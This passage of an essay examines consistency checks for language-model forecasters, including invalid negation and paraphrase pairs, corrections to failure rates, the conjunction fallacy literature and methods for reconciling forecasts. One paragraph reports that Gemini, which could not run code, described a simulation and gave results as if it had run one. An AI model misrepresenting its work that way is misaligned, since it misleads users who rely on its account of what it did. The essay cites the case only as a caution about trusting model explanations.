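That is a reasonable conclusion about the models in general, but it doesn't explain any particular violation. The earlier question and answer stayed in the chat, so a model that had just given 35% could subtract that from 100% without making a separate forecast about Taiwan.

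To diagnose a flagged violation, I'd show the forecaster both questions with their full resolution criteria, leave out all earlier forecasts, and ask for only one of the probabilities. I'd then show the same two questions in a new chat and ask for the other probability. The forecaster can notice a clause it overlooked, but it can't get the second probability by subtracting the first from 100%.

If the two answers now fit together, the forecaster probably missed or misread something before. If they still don't, the problem may be in the questions. The careful forecaster in the crop example gave 50% to a good season and 40% to a bad one because both questions resolved No if the ministry published no usable figures. Seeing the questions side by side wouldn't change either answer, because both could still resolve No.

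### Asking for the gap or overlap

In a negation check, a coherent forecaster's probabilities sum to 1 minus the gap plus the overlap, so the tester can ask about the gap or the overlap directly. In the crop example, the tester could ask, "Will the ministry fail to publish usable figures by the end of August?" An answer of 10% would account for the whole shortfall, while 1% would leave 9 points unexplained. This question should also go in a new chat, and it shouldn't mention that anything needs explaining.

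For the Taiwan pair, the writer meant the second question to resolve Yes if China neither blockades nor quarantines Taiwan. A reader could instead take it to mean one of these:

- China doesn't blockade Taiwan, or it does quarantine it.
- At least one of the two, a blockade or a quarantine, doesn't happen.

Suppose Gemini used the "doesn't blockade, or does quarantine" reading. The question then resolves Yes unless China imposes a blockade without a quarantine, so by answering 88%, Gemini gave that outcome 12%. It gave 35% to a blockade or quarantine of any kind, which leaves 23% for outcomes that include a quarantine. Both questions resolve Yes in those outcomes, so the two answers should add up to exactly 123%, as they do.

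The tester can check this by asking Gemini for the probability of a quarantine, whether or not a blockade also occurs. An answer near 23% would be evidence of the misreading. If the answer is 5%, the misreading can explain at most 5 of the 23 extra percentage points.

Neither misreading can explain Gemma's answers. Under both, more outcomes count as Yes on the second question, so a forecaster who gives 15% to the original should give at least 85% to the misread negation. Gemma gave 80%. The 5-point shortfall could be noise, or Gemma might have interpreted "quarantine" differently in the two chats, since the questions don't define it.

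The direction of the difference is also informative for another pair of questions, about whether courts will "block" or "strike down" restrictions on mail-in ballots. Filbry and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so "strike down" should get the lower probability. Qwen's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" could therefore be coherent. Gemini gave 30% and 35%, and Gemma gave 60% and 70%. Both gave "strike down" the higher probability, so the difference in wording doesn't explain their violations.

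The most convincing test is to fix the wording and ask again. The Taiwan negation could become "Will China neither blockade nor quarantine Taiwan before 1 September 2026?" If Gemini's average answer drops from 88% to 65% with the new wording, the old wording caused the violation. If the answer stays near 88%, the position of "NOT" contributed little to the violation.

### Reading the forecaster's explanation

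A forecaster's explanations may show that it interpreted the questions differently. For example, it might count coast-guard inspections as a quarantine in one chat but only a naval blockade in another. The tester should look for differences in definitions, dates and default rules, and should ask for the explanation before the number so that the model is less likely to justify a figure it has already given.

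Such explanations aren't always accurate. In another experiment, Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini to work out which of four fictional proteins had produced certain measurements. The calculation required a numerical simulation, but Gemini couldn't run code. It described drawing random samples and reported results as though it had run the simulation. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%.

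Asking the forecaster to apply the questions is safer than asking it to explain them. Suppose China's coast guard stops every cargo ship bound for Taiwan throughout August, and China announces a quarantine but no blockade. The tester describes this to the forecaster and asks, in separate chats, how each Taiwan question would resolve. If the forecaster answers Yes both times, it treats the questions as overlapping. If it answers Yes to the original and No to the negation, it treats them as opposites, as intended, at least in this case.

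### Judging the questions without seeing the forecasts

Someone who knows that a set failed will often find a reason to blame the questions, but that reason is an excuse if they would have given the opposite one for the opposite result. Gemini's total was 123%, which a tester could blame on the ambiguous "NOT". If the total had been 77%, the same tester could have blamed the lack of a definition for "quarantine", because a resolver might answer No to both questions in an unclear case.

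A gap in the resolution criteria can be real even if it is identified only after the violation is flagged. It should follow from a specific clause or omission in the questions, and the probability that the outcome falls in the gap, obtained in a separate query, should match the size of the violation. Rewording the questions to close the gap should also remove the violation.

Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts and doesn't know which sets failed needs to judge the relation between the questions. In one negation pair from Filbry and colleagues, the first question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and the second is whether he will "still be" chief executive on 1 January 2027. A reviewer can see without any forecasts that both questions resolve No if he resigns voluntarily in 2026.

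The reviewer should get passing sets as well as flagged ones, because auditing only the flagged sets makes the forecaster look too coherent. Suppose a test has 900 valid pairs and 100 invalid ones, and a forecaster fails 180 of the valid pairs and 50 of the invalid ones. Its failure rate on valid pairs is 20%. If reviewers inspect the 230 flagged pairs and remove the 50 invalid ones, 180 failures remain among 950 pairs, which is 18.9%. This rate is too low because the 950 pairs still include the 50 invalid ones that the forecaster passed.

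Reviewers who want to excuse the forecaster make this worse. If they also discard 15% of the valid pairs that the forecaster failed, its failure rate drops to 16.6%. If they were equally strict with all 1,000 pairs, they would discard 15% of the valid pairs, passed and failed alike, and the rate would stay at 20%.

### The Linda problem

Psychologists have argued for decades about the same question with human forecasters. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) told participants about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

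Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of more than three decades of experiments, reports that 80–90% of participants ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Most people also thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

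Critics such as Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer replied that the participants might have understood the words differently from the experimenters. Suppose someone gives Linda a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller, a 1% chance of being a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and a 70% chance of being a feminist of any occupation. Her answers depend on how she reads the statements:

| Reading | "Bank teller" | "Bank teller and feminist" |
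|---|---|---|
| As the experimenters intended | 5% | 4% |
| "Bank teller" means a bank teller who isn't a feminist | 1% | 4% |
| "And" means "given": a feminist, given that she is a bank teller | 5% | 80% |
| "And" means "or" | 5% | 71% |

Only the first row satisfies the rule, although all four come from the same coherent beliefs. People do sometimes use "and" in these other ways. For example, someone who "invited friends and colleagues" to a party probably didn't invite only colleagues who were also friends. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" or "easy to imagine", in which case the answers aren't probabilities.

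Researchers tested these explanations by blocking one reading at a time. To stop people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", some experiments added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Others, including one by Tentori, Bonini and Osherson in 2004, listed the "but not" version as a separate option, which gave people little reason to read the plain statement that way. The fallacy became less common but was still the most frequent result.

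Asking people to bet avoids relying on the word "probable", which is ambiguous. A bet on "p" wins whenever a bet on "p and q" does, so at the same stakes nobody who wants to win money should prefer the bet on "p and q". *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) used bets together with statements that were clearly conjunctions. People committed the fallacy as often when betting as when given the usual instructions about probability.

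The review reports that the fallacy was less common in betting experiments than in the original scenarios, though most participants still committed it. Sides and colleagues' finding can also be right, because they compared two sets of instructions within their own experiments, where the statements were already clearer than the one about Linda.

In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) tried to prevent the misreadings of both statements in one betting experiment. They discouraged participants from reading "p" as "p and not q", and reminded them that "both events must happen" for the compound bet to pay. Many still valued the compound bet above the simple one.

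Hertwig, Benz and Krauss argued in 2008, with supporting experiments, that supposed conjunction fallacies could reflect sensible interpretations of "and". In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) ran two new experiments using their critics' procedure for checking how participants interpreted the word, and got results that contradicted the critics'. Tentori and her co-authors have also checked the interpretation with Venn diagrams, and by asking participants whether the "and" statement implied that both parts were true, and still found that the fallacy was common.

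According to the review, the original rates were somewhat inflated, but a carefully worded experiment with a suitable scenario can still produce the fallacy in more than half of judgments. I think the case for a real error is strong because the fallacy persisted under separate controls for each of the main misreadings. The case would be stronger if more independent groups had run the experiments, since Bonini, Osherson and Tentori each worked on several of those described here.

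We can't tell from the fall in the rate exactly how many of the original answers came from misreadings. Listing "bank teller and not a feminist" as an option clarifies the wording, but it also makes it easier to see that bank tellers include both feminists and non-feminists. Some participants may have understood the original statements and reasoned better with this hint. Similarly, a language model that becomes coherent after the tester adds a clarification may already have understood the original question.

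### When noise predicts a different pattern

Random error could also explain the conjunction fallacy. If people's judgments vary around coherent probabilities, they will sometimes rank two statements in the wrong order, and should do so most often when the correct probabilities are close.

The review describes an experiment from 2013 that tested this prediction. Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of these statements:

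- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Nearly everybody owns an umbrella, so the umbrella statement is almost as probable as the plain one. Noise should therefore lead people to choose it by mistake more often than the music statement. But 83% of the wrong answers were for music lessons and 17% for the umbrella. In a similar question about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers were for "can ski" and 21% for "has a driving license", although participants thought having a license was more probable than being able to ski.

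The researchers attribute the error to people judging how strongly the evidence supports the added detail instead of how probable the whole statement is. For example, a violin degree is evidence of giving music lessons but has little to do with umbrellas.

A tester can look for patterns in a forecaster's violations. If noise causes the reversals in a series of Nvidia thresholds, reversals should be more common between $150 and $140 than between $150 and $100, where the correct probabilities are further apart. If distant thresholds come out in the wrong order just as often, the forecaster has a problem that averaging won't fix.

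### When the wording changes the belief

Wording can also change a forecaster's probability without changing what she thinks the question means. Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, says that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem more or less likely. Each description A has a level of support s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to an alternative B is

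$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Describing an event by its parts, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase its support because it reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise neglect. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, participants estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

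Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a flight will leave late. If "late" has a support of 4 and "on time" a support of 6, she answers 40%. Another version of the question asks whether the flight will leave late "because of weather, a technical fault, a staff shortage or anything else". If the list raises the support for "late" to 6, she answers 50%. The two questions have the same Yes-set, and her violation score is just over 0.010.

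This violation is real, which the tester can confirm by asking the forecaster to resolve both questions on the same invented outcomes. If she resolves them the same way every time, she understands that the questions are equivalent, and only her belief has changed. The list of causes may have reminded her of one she had forgotten, so 50% could well be the better forecast, but she still gave two different probabilities to what she recognises as the same event. Rewriting the questions until she passes would hide a weakness the test was meant to find.

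Support theory also predicts that a forecaster can pass a negation check and fail a partition check when both checks are valid. If she compares the same two descriptions in both negation questions, the formula makes her answers sum to 1. In a partition of three or more outcomes, she compares each outcome with a vague "anything else". She gives "anything else" too little support because it isn't unpacked into specific outcomes, so her probabilities sum to more than 1 even if the outcomes don't overlap.

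In one of the paraphrase pairs from Filbry and colleagues, wording may have affected a model's belief. One question asks whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan will cause "at least 1,000 deaths" before 2027, and the other asks whether the death toll will "reach four figures" by then. The thresholds are the same, but Gemini gave 3% to the first question and 10% to the second. If the difference persists over repeated runs, and Gemini resolves both questions the same way when given invented death tolls, the wording has changed its forecast. Gemma and Qwen both gave 20% to the first question and 10% to the second, so the wording doesn't shift every model's forecast in the same direction.

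## Measuring how invalid question sets distort consistency scores

A tester can investigate a handful of flagged violations one by one, but published results usually give a failure rate over hundreds of question sets. If some of those sets are invalid, the published figure mixes two different rates. Let a be the share of sets that are invalid, v the forecaster's failure rate on valid sets, and f its failure rate on invalid ones. The observed rate r is

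$$r = (1-a)v + af$$

so the rate that measures the forecaster is

$$v = \frac{r - af}{1-a}$$

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions that resolve by 2028, using 300 question sets for each consistency check. It failed 7% of the implication sets and 49% of the negation sets. They don't report how many sets were invalid. If 5% were, and GPT-4o failed 80% of those, each check would have 15 invalid sets, 12 of which would count as failures. Those 12 would be a small part of the roughly 147 negation failures, but more than half of the 21 implication failures.

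Other assumptions give different corrections:

| Invalid share (a) | Failure rate on invalid sets (f) | Corrected implication rate | Corrected negation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 7.0% | 49.0% |
| 2% | 80% | 5.5% | 48.4% |
| 5% | 80% | 3.2% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 5.3% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 80% | Impossible | 45.6% |

In the fourth row, the corrected negation rate exceeds the observed one because GPT-4o fails a smaller share of the invalid pairs than of the valid ones. The last row is impossible for implication because the invalid sets alone would produce an 8% failure rate. A low observed rate therefore limits how many invalid sets the forecaster can have failed, though not how many it passed.

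The same f is unlikely to fit every check. A negation pair fails if its two probabilities sum to too much or too little, but an implication fails only if the supposedly weaker question gets a clearly lower probability. Many invalid implications will therefore pass, so an f of 80% may be too high for them.

Average violation scores also combine valid and invalid question sets, and a single invalid set can visibly change them. In the earlier Mars crew example, a coherent forecaster answered 0.05 to a question and 0.05 to its supposed negation, for a score of 1.66. Across 300 sets, that score adds 0.0055 to the average. GPT-4o's average on negation was 0.033, so one such pair could account for a sixth of it.

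To apply the correction, the tester needs a from an audit and f from the forecaster's answers to the sets the auditors found invalid. When a check has few failures, a shortcut is to have people review every failed set and a random sample of those that passed. In the example, 12 of the 21 failed implications would turn out to be invalid. If reviewers estimate from the sample that another 3 of the 279 passing sets are invalid, the corrected rate is 9 out of 285, or 3.2%. As before, the reviewers shouldn't know which sets failed.

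*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses a similar problem, in which a language model makes mistakes when grading answers. It proposes having people grade a sample too, measuring how often the model recognises correct and incorrect answers, and using those two rates to correct the score. The confidence interval must then include the uncertainty from both the test and the human-graded sample. The interval for a corrected consistency score must also include both. With 300 sets, GPT-4o's 7% has a 95% interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%, before accounting for invalid sets.

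### When the ranking reverses

A tester who only wants to know which of two forecasters is more coherent might hope that invalid sets affect both equally. But a forecaster who reads the resolution criteria closely will fail more invalid sets than one who skims the titles:

| Forecaster | Failure rate on valid sets | Failure rate on invalid sets | Observed rate if 5% are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
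| Careful | 2% | 90% | 6.4% |
| Inattentive | 4% | 10% | 4.3% |

The careful forecaster is twice as good on the valid sets but looks worse overall. Let d be her advantage on valid sets and D her disadvantage on invalid ones. The two observed rates are equal when (1 − a)d = aD, so the order reverses once the invalid share exceeds

$$a^* = \frac{d}{d + D}$$

Here d is 2 points and D is 80 points, so the ranking reverses once about 2.4% of the sets are invalid.

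If the two forecasters instead failed 20% and 40% of the valid sets, with the same D, the invalid share would have to reach 20% to reverse their order. Small invalid shares matter most when both forecasters are nearly coherent. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, for example, most models scored very highly on both consistency measures, so a few badly detected sets could affect the models' order.

The tester also has to measure f separately for each forecaster. Using 50% for both in this example would still give the careful forecaster the worse score after the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) has a similar warning about comparing models with a language-model judge. The judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so anyone who uses the same rates for all of them has to justify it. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put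 the wrong one ahead.

Some differences are too large to blame on invalid sets. These are more of the 2024 failure rates from Paleka and colleagues:

| Check | GPT-4o-mini, news-generated questions | o1-mini, news-generated questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 53% | 37% |
| Negation | 43% | 52% | 49% |
| And/or | 38% | 57% | 46% |
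| Conditional | 88% | 66% | 66% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed more often than the simpler GPT-4o-mini on four of these five checks. On the paraphrase check, where the failure rates were 53% and 27%, o1-mini's forecasts probably were less consistent. More careful reading of the criteria could explain that gap only if at least 26% of the pairs were invalid. Even that minimum assumes that o1-mini failed every invalid pair, GPT-4o-mini passed them all, and the two were equally consistent on valid pairs. For negation, an invalid share of 9% could be enough, so careful reading remains a possible explanation there.

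### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

Consistency scores would be more useful if they predicted accuracy, since a tester can compute them years before the questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues tested this by comparing each forecaster's violation scores with its Brier score on questions that had already resolved. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. These are the correlations for the arbitrage score:

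| Check | Questions from Metaculus and Manifold | News-generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Limits on "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation arises partly because better models are better at both tasks. They also compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined arbitrage score therefore correlates with Brier scores only slightly more strongly than results on an exam unrelated to forecasting. Their second violation score, which allows for sampling noise, has stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

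Invalid pairs could explain the negative correlation for negation on news questions. If some negations copied a missing-data rule, as in the crop example, forecasters who allowed for missing data would be both more accurate and more likely to fail the negation check. The low correlations for the two checks with "or" questions also fit this explanation, because those questions merge resolution criteria, which is hard to do correctly.

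Other results in the same paper fit this explanation less well. Conditional questions are also hard to write, but the conditional check has the highest correlation on the Metaculus and Manifold questions and nearly the highest on the news questions. If invalid negations were much more common among the news questions, o1-mini should probably have failed more of those pairs, but it failed 52% of them, compared with 58% of the pairs from Metaculus and Manifold.

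Several explanations have nothing to do with the wording:

- **Few forecasters.** Paleka and colleagues list 15, and left out any that did worse than answering 50% to everything. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.21. Several of the 15 are the same model with two different prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.
- **Hedging.** A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check without knowing anything. A more accurate one might answer 3% and 92%, and fail.
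- **Unequal knowledge.** A strong model can have a worse Brier score than a weak one if its training data ends earlier.
- **Leaked answers.** Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that information from after the forecast date can reach a model in many ways, which makes accuracy results hard to trust.

Paleka and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, but they released the question sets, forecasts and scores. Someone could audit the 300 negation pairs from the news questions, remove the invalid ones and recompute the correlation. If the correlation stayed negative, the wording would not be the cause.

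The stock-return events in *Dutch Books for Language Models* avoid the problem of ambiguous wording. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91. A trader could guarantee about 100 times as much profit against the most incoherent model as against the most coherent one, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

This is good evidence that consistency can correlate with accuracy when every set is valid, at least for stock returns. Part of the correlation is built in, because an incoherent group of forecasts always has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score. Several of the models may also have seen the returns in their training data, which would improve their accuracy. A forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent, so the correlation also depends on which forecasters are compared.

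### Forcing forecasts to fit a false relation

If incoherent forecasts always have a better coherent alternative, correcting them automatically seems natural. For a negation pair, geometry explains why a better alternative always exists. On a graph with the forecast for the question on one axis and the forecast for its negation on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. Moving any other forecast to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both outcomes, so the total squared error falls whichever one occurs.

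The guarantee fails if both questions can resolve No, because the point (0, 0) isn't on the line. In the Mars example, the forecaster's correct answers move from 0.05 each to 0.5 each. Her expected Brier score on each question rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing about spaceflight.

Even when a relation is valid, correcting forecasts to satisfy it can make an individual forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster who puts 40% on a candidate winning by at least 1% and 50% on the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction that makes these forecasts consistent changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse. The total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more. If the relation is invalid, the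 correction can increase the total error.

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to test whether such corrections help in practice. It takes a question, generates related ones, gets a forecast for each from GPT-4o-mini, and returns an adjusted forecast for the original question. These adjusted forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The system combines the first two forecasts to get about 0.55 for the question, and the last two to get about 0.65 for the paraphrase.

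One remedy is to apply the procedure to its own output several times. That gets expensive quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that using all ten checks would cost about 2 cents per question for one round and about $2,500 for four nested rounds, so they tried only a few combinations. These are the results on news-generated questions after four rounds:

| Relation enforced | Negation failures | Paraphrase failures | Conditional failures | Brier score |
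|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Average over two conditions | 53% | 18% | 87% | 0.173 |

The last row enforces the earlier check that averages two conditional forecasts.

The system became much more consistent on the negation and paraphrase checks when it enforced them. Its accuracy and its consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. Enforcing negation made the Brier score worse, mostly in the first round, when it rose from 0.185 to 0.204.

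Faulty negations could have caused this by pulling good forecasts towards a false relation. Valid negations could also have caused it if GPT-4o-mini forecasts negated questions badly, because the geometric guarantee covers the total error on a question and its negation, while these Brier scores cover only the original questions. But Kotawala's corrections improved the Brier score for negations, so enforcing the negation relation isn't always harmful.

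A low failure rate after such corrections is weak evidence that the question sets are valid. If the system generates the same faulty negation as the test, it will push the two forecasts towards a sum of 1 and pass the test even though the pair is invalid.

### Reconciling forecasts by their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues argue that the numbers alone can't show which of two conflicting forecasts is wrong, but the reasons behind them might. Their method has three stages:

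1. Claude Opus 4.7 takes a question from ForecastBench and writes related ones: a negation, a chain of implications and, for some questions, the other outcomes of a partition. The resulting groups contain about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the group and produces a new forecast for each question.

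The smaller model was trained on three goals with roughly equal weight: accuracy on the original questions, consistency within the group, and closeness to the first forecasts. The accuracy and closeness goals give some protection against an invalid set because they penalize moving a good forecast to fit a false relation.

The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. Squared errors fell by 89% for negations and 90% for partitions, and violations in the implication chains fell by 83%. Yuan and colleagues compared this with other methods and with versions of their own that lacked one component:

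| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in negation and partition errors | Change in chain violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that fits the relations | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the relations | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
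| Full method without the consistency goal | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

The fourth row is a warning, since GPT-5.1 achieved perfect consistency by making its forecasts less accurate. The last two rows suggest that consistency contributed little to the full method's accuracy. The Brier score improved by about as much without the consistency goal or without any related questions, while removing the reasons reduced the improvement far more. The related questions and the consistency goal mainly made the forecasts consistent with each other, which is still valuable to someone basing a decision on several of them.

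Averaging ten runs also helps estimate how much of the original inconsistency could come from invalid sets. If the runs are independent, averaging removes nine-tenths of the random part of the squared error and none of the persistent part. Invalid sets contribute mainly to the persistent part, which also includes any errors the forecaster makes in every run. The negation error fell from 0.047 to 0.011, which implies a persistent part of about 0.007, or 15% of the original error. The partition error fell only from 0.224 to 0.176, which implies that about three-quarters of the original error was persistent.

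Yuan and colleagues guarded against invalid sets with a language-model judge and a manual audit:

| Type of set | Written | Approved by the judge | Audited | Found invalid | Upper limit on the invalid share (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Implication chain | 1,587 | 1,562 | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Partition | 404 | 369 | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |

They call the last figure a limit on the judge's "false negative rate", which usually means the share of invalid sets that the judge misses. Because the audit covers only approved sets, it instead measures the share of approved sets that are invalid, which is the a in the mixture formula. They also pool the three audits to get a limit of 2.0%, but this assumes that the three types are equally common, and each of the other two types outnumbers partitions by more than four to one.

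Most of the partition error must have come from GPT-5.1, even if the share of invalid partitions was at the higher limit of 5.8%. For invalid partitions to cause all of the persistent error at that rate, each would need a squared error of about 2.9, which means its probabilities would sum to about 1.7 more or less than they should. A gap can lower the sum by at most 1, so the invalid partitions would need very large overlaps. The negation result is less certain, because a 35-point gap or overlap in 5.8% of the pairs would explain all of the persistent error.

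The Brier score on the negated questions improved by 20%, but Yuan and colleagues inferred the answers from the original questions instead of resolving the negations separately. This accuracy result therefore depends more directly on each negation being the exact opposite of its original. If the outcome fell in a gap between the two questions, both should have resolved No, but this method would score the negation as Yes and reward a forecaster for assuming that exactly one of them must resolve Yes.

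### What to publish with a consistency score

Reports should give the invalid share next to the score, with its interval and the number of sets audited. Suppose auditors check 100 of the implication sets that GPT-4o answered and find two invalid ones, which puts the invalid share at an estimated 2%, with an upper limit of about 6%. If GPT-4o failed 80% of the invalid sets, its corrected failure rate on implication is about 5.5%, but it could be as low as 2.3% if the invalid share is at the upper limit. The same audit result for negation would change that failure rate only from 49% to between 47% and 49%. Reporting both ranges shows readers that the negation result is much more reliable than the implication result.

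Studies also need to report results separately for each check, because the average score can fall while the score for one check rises. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training a model on forecasting questions reduced its average arbitrage score by 15% on the 2028 question sets from Paleka and colleagues. The score for implications fell from 0.010 to 0.003, but the score for negations rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

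The trained model might have become better at noticing gaps in the negation pairs, but if 5% of the pairs were invalid, its average score on those would have to rise by 0.4 to explain the whole increase. Answers of 0.2 and 0.2 score about 0.45, so nearly every invalid pair would need a huge gap that the model had previously overlooked. Unless invalid pairs were much more common than that, training probably made the model less consistent on negations. Readers can work this out only because the results are broken down by check.

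A third useful figure is the score after removing every doubtful set, including those that reviewers couldn't agree on. The tester should remove the same sets for every forecaster and choose them without looking at the forecasts. If removing them reverses the ranking of two forecasters, the test hasn't established which is more coherent.

The publication should also include the forecasting prompt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times as incoherent, even though the events and their relations stayed the same. Two testers who use identical question sets could therefore report very different scores for the same model if their prompts differ.

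Finally, readers need the full text of every question, including the body, exactly as the forecaster saw it. They can't find a copied default rule or a missing outcome from titles or short labels alone. But developers can train on published questions, and Paleka and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks could keep some secret. A tester who does this can publish a random sample immediately and the rest when retiring the benchmark, so that others can eventually check every set.
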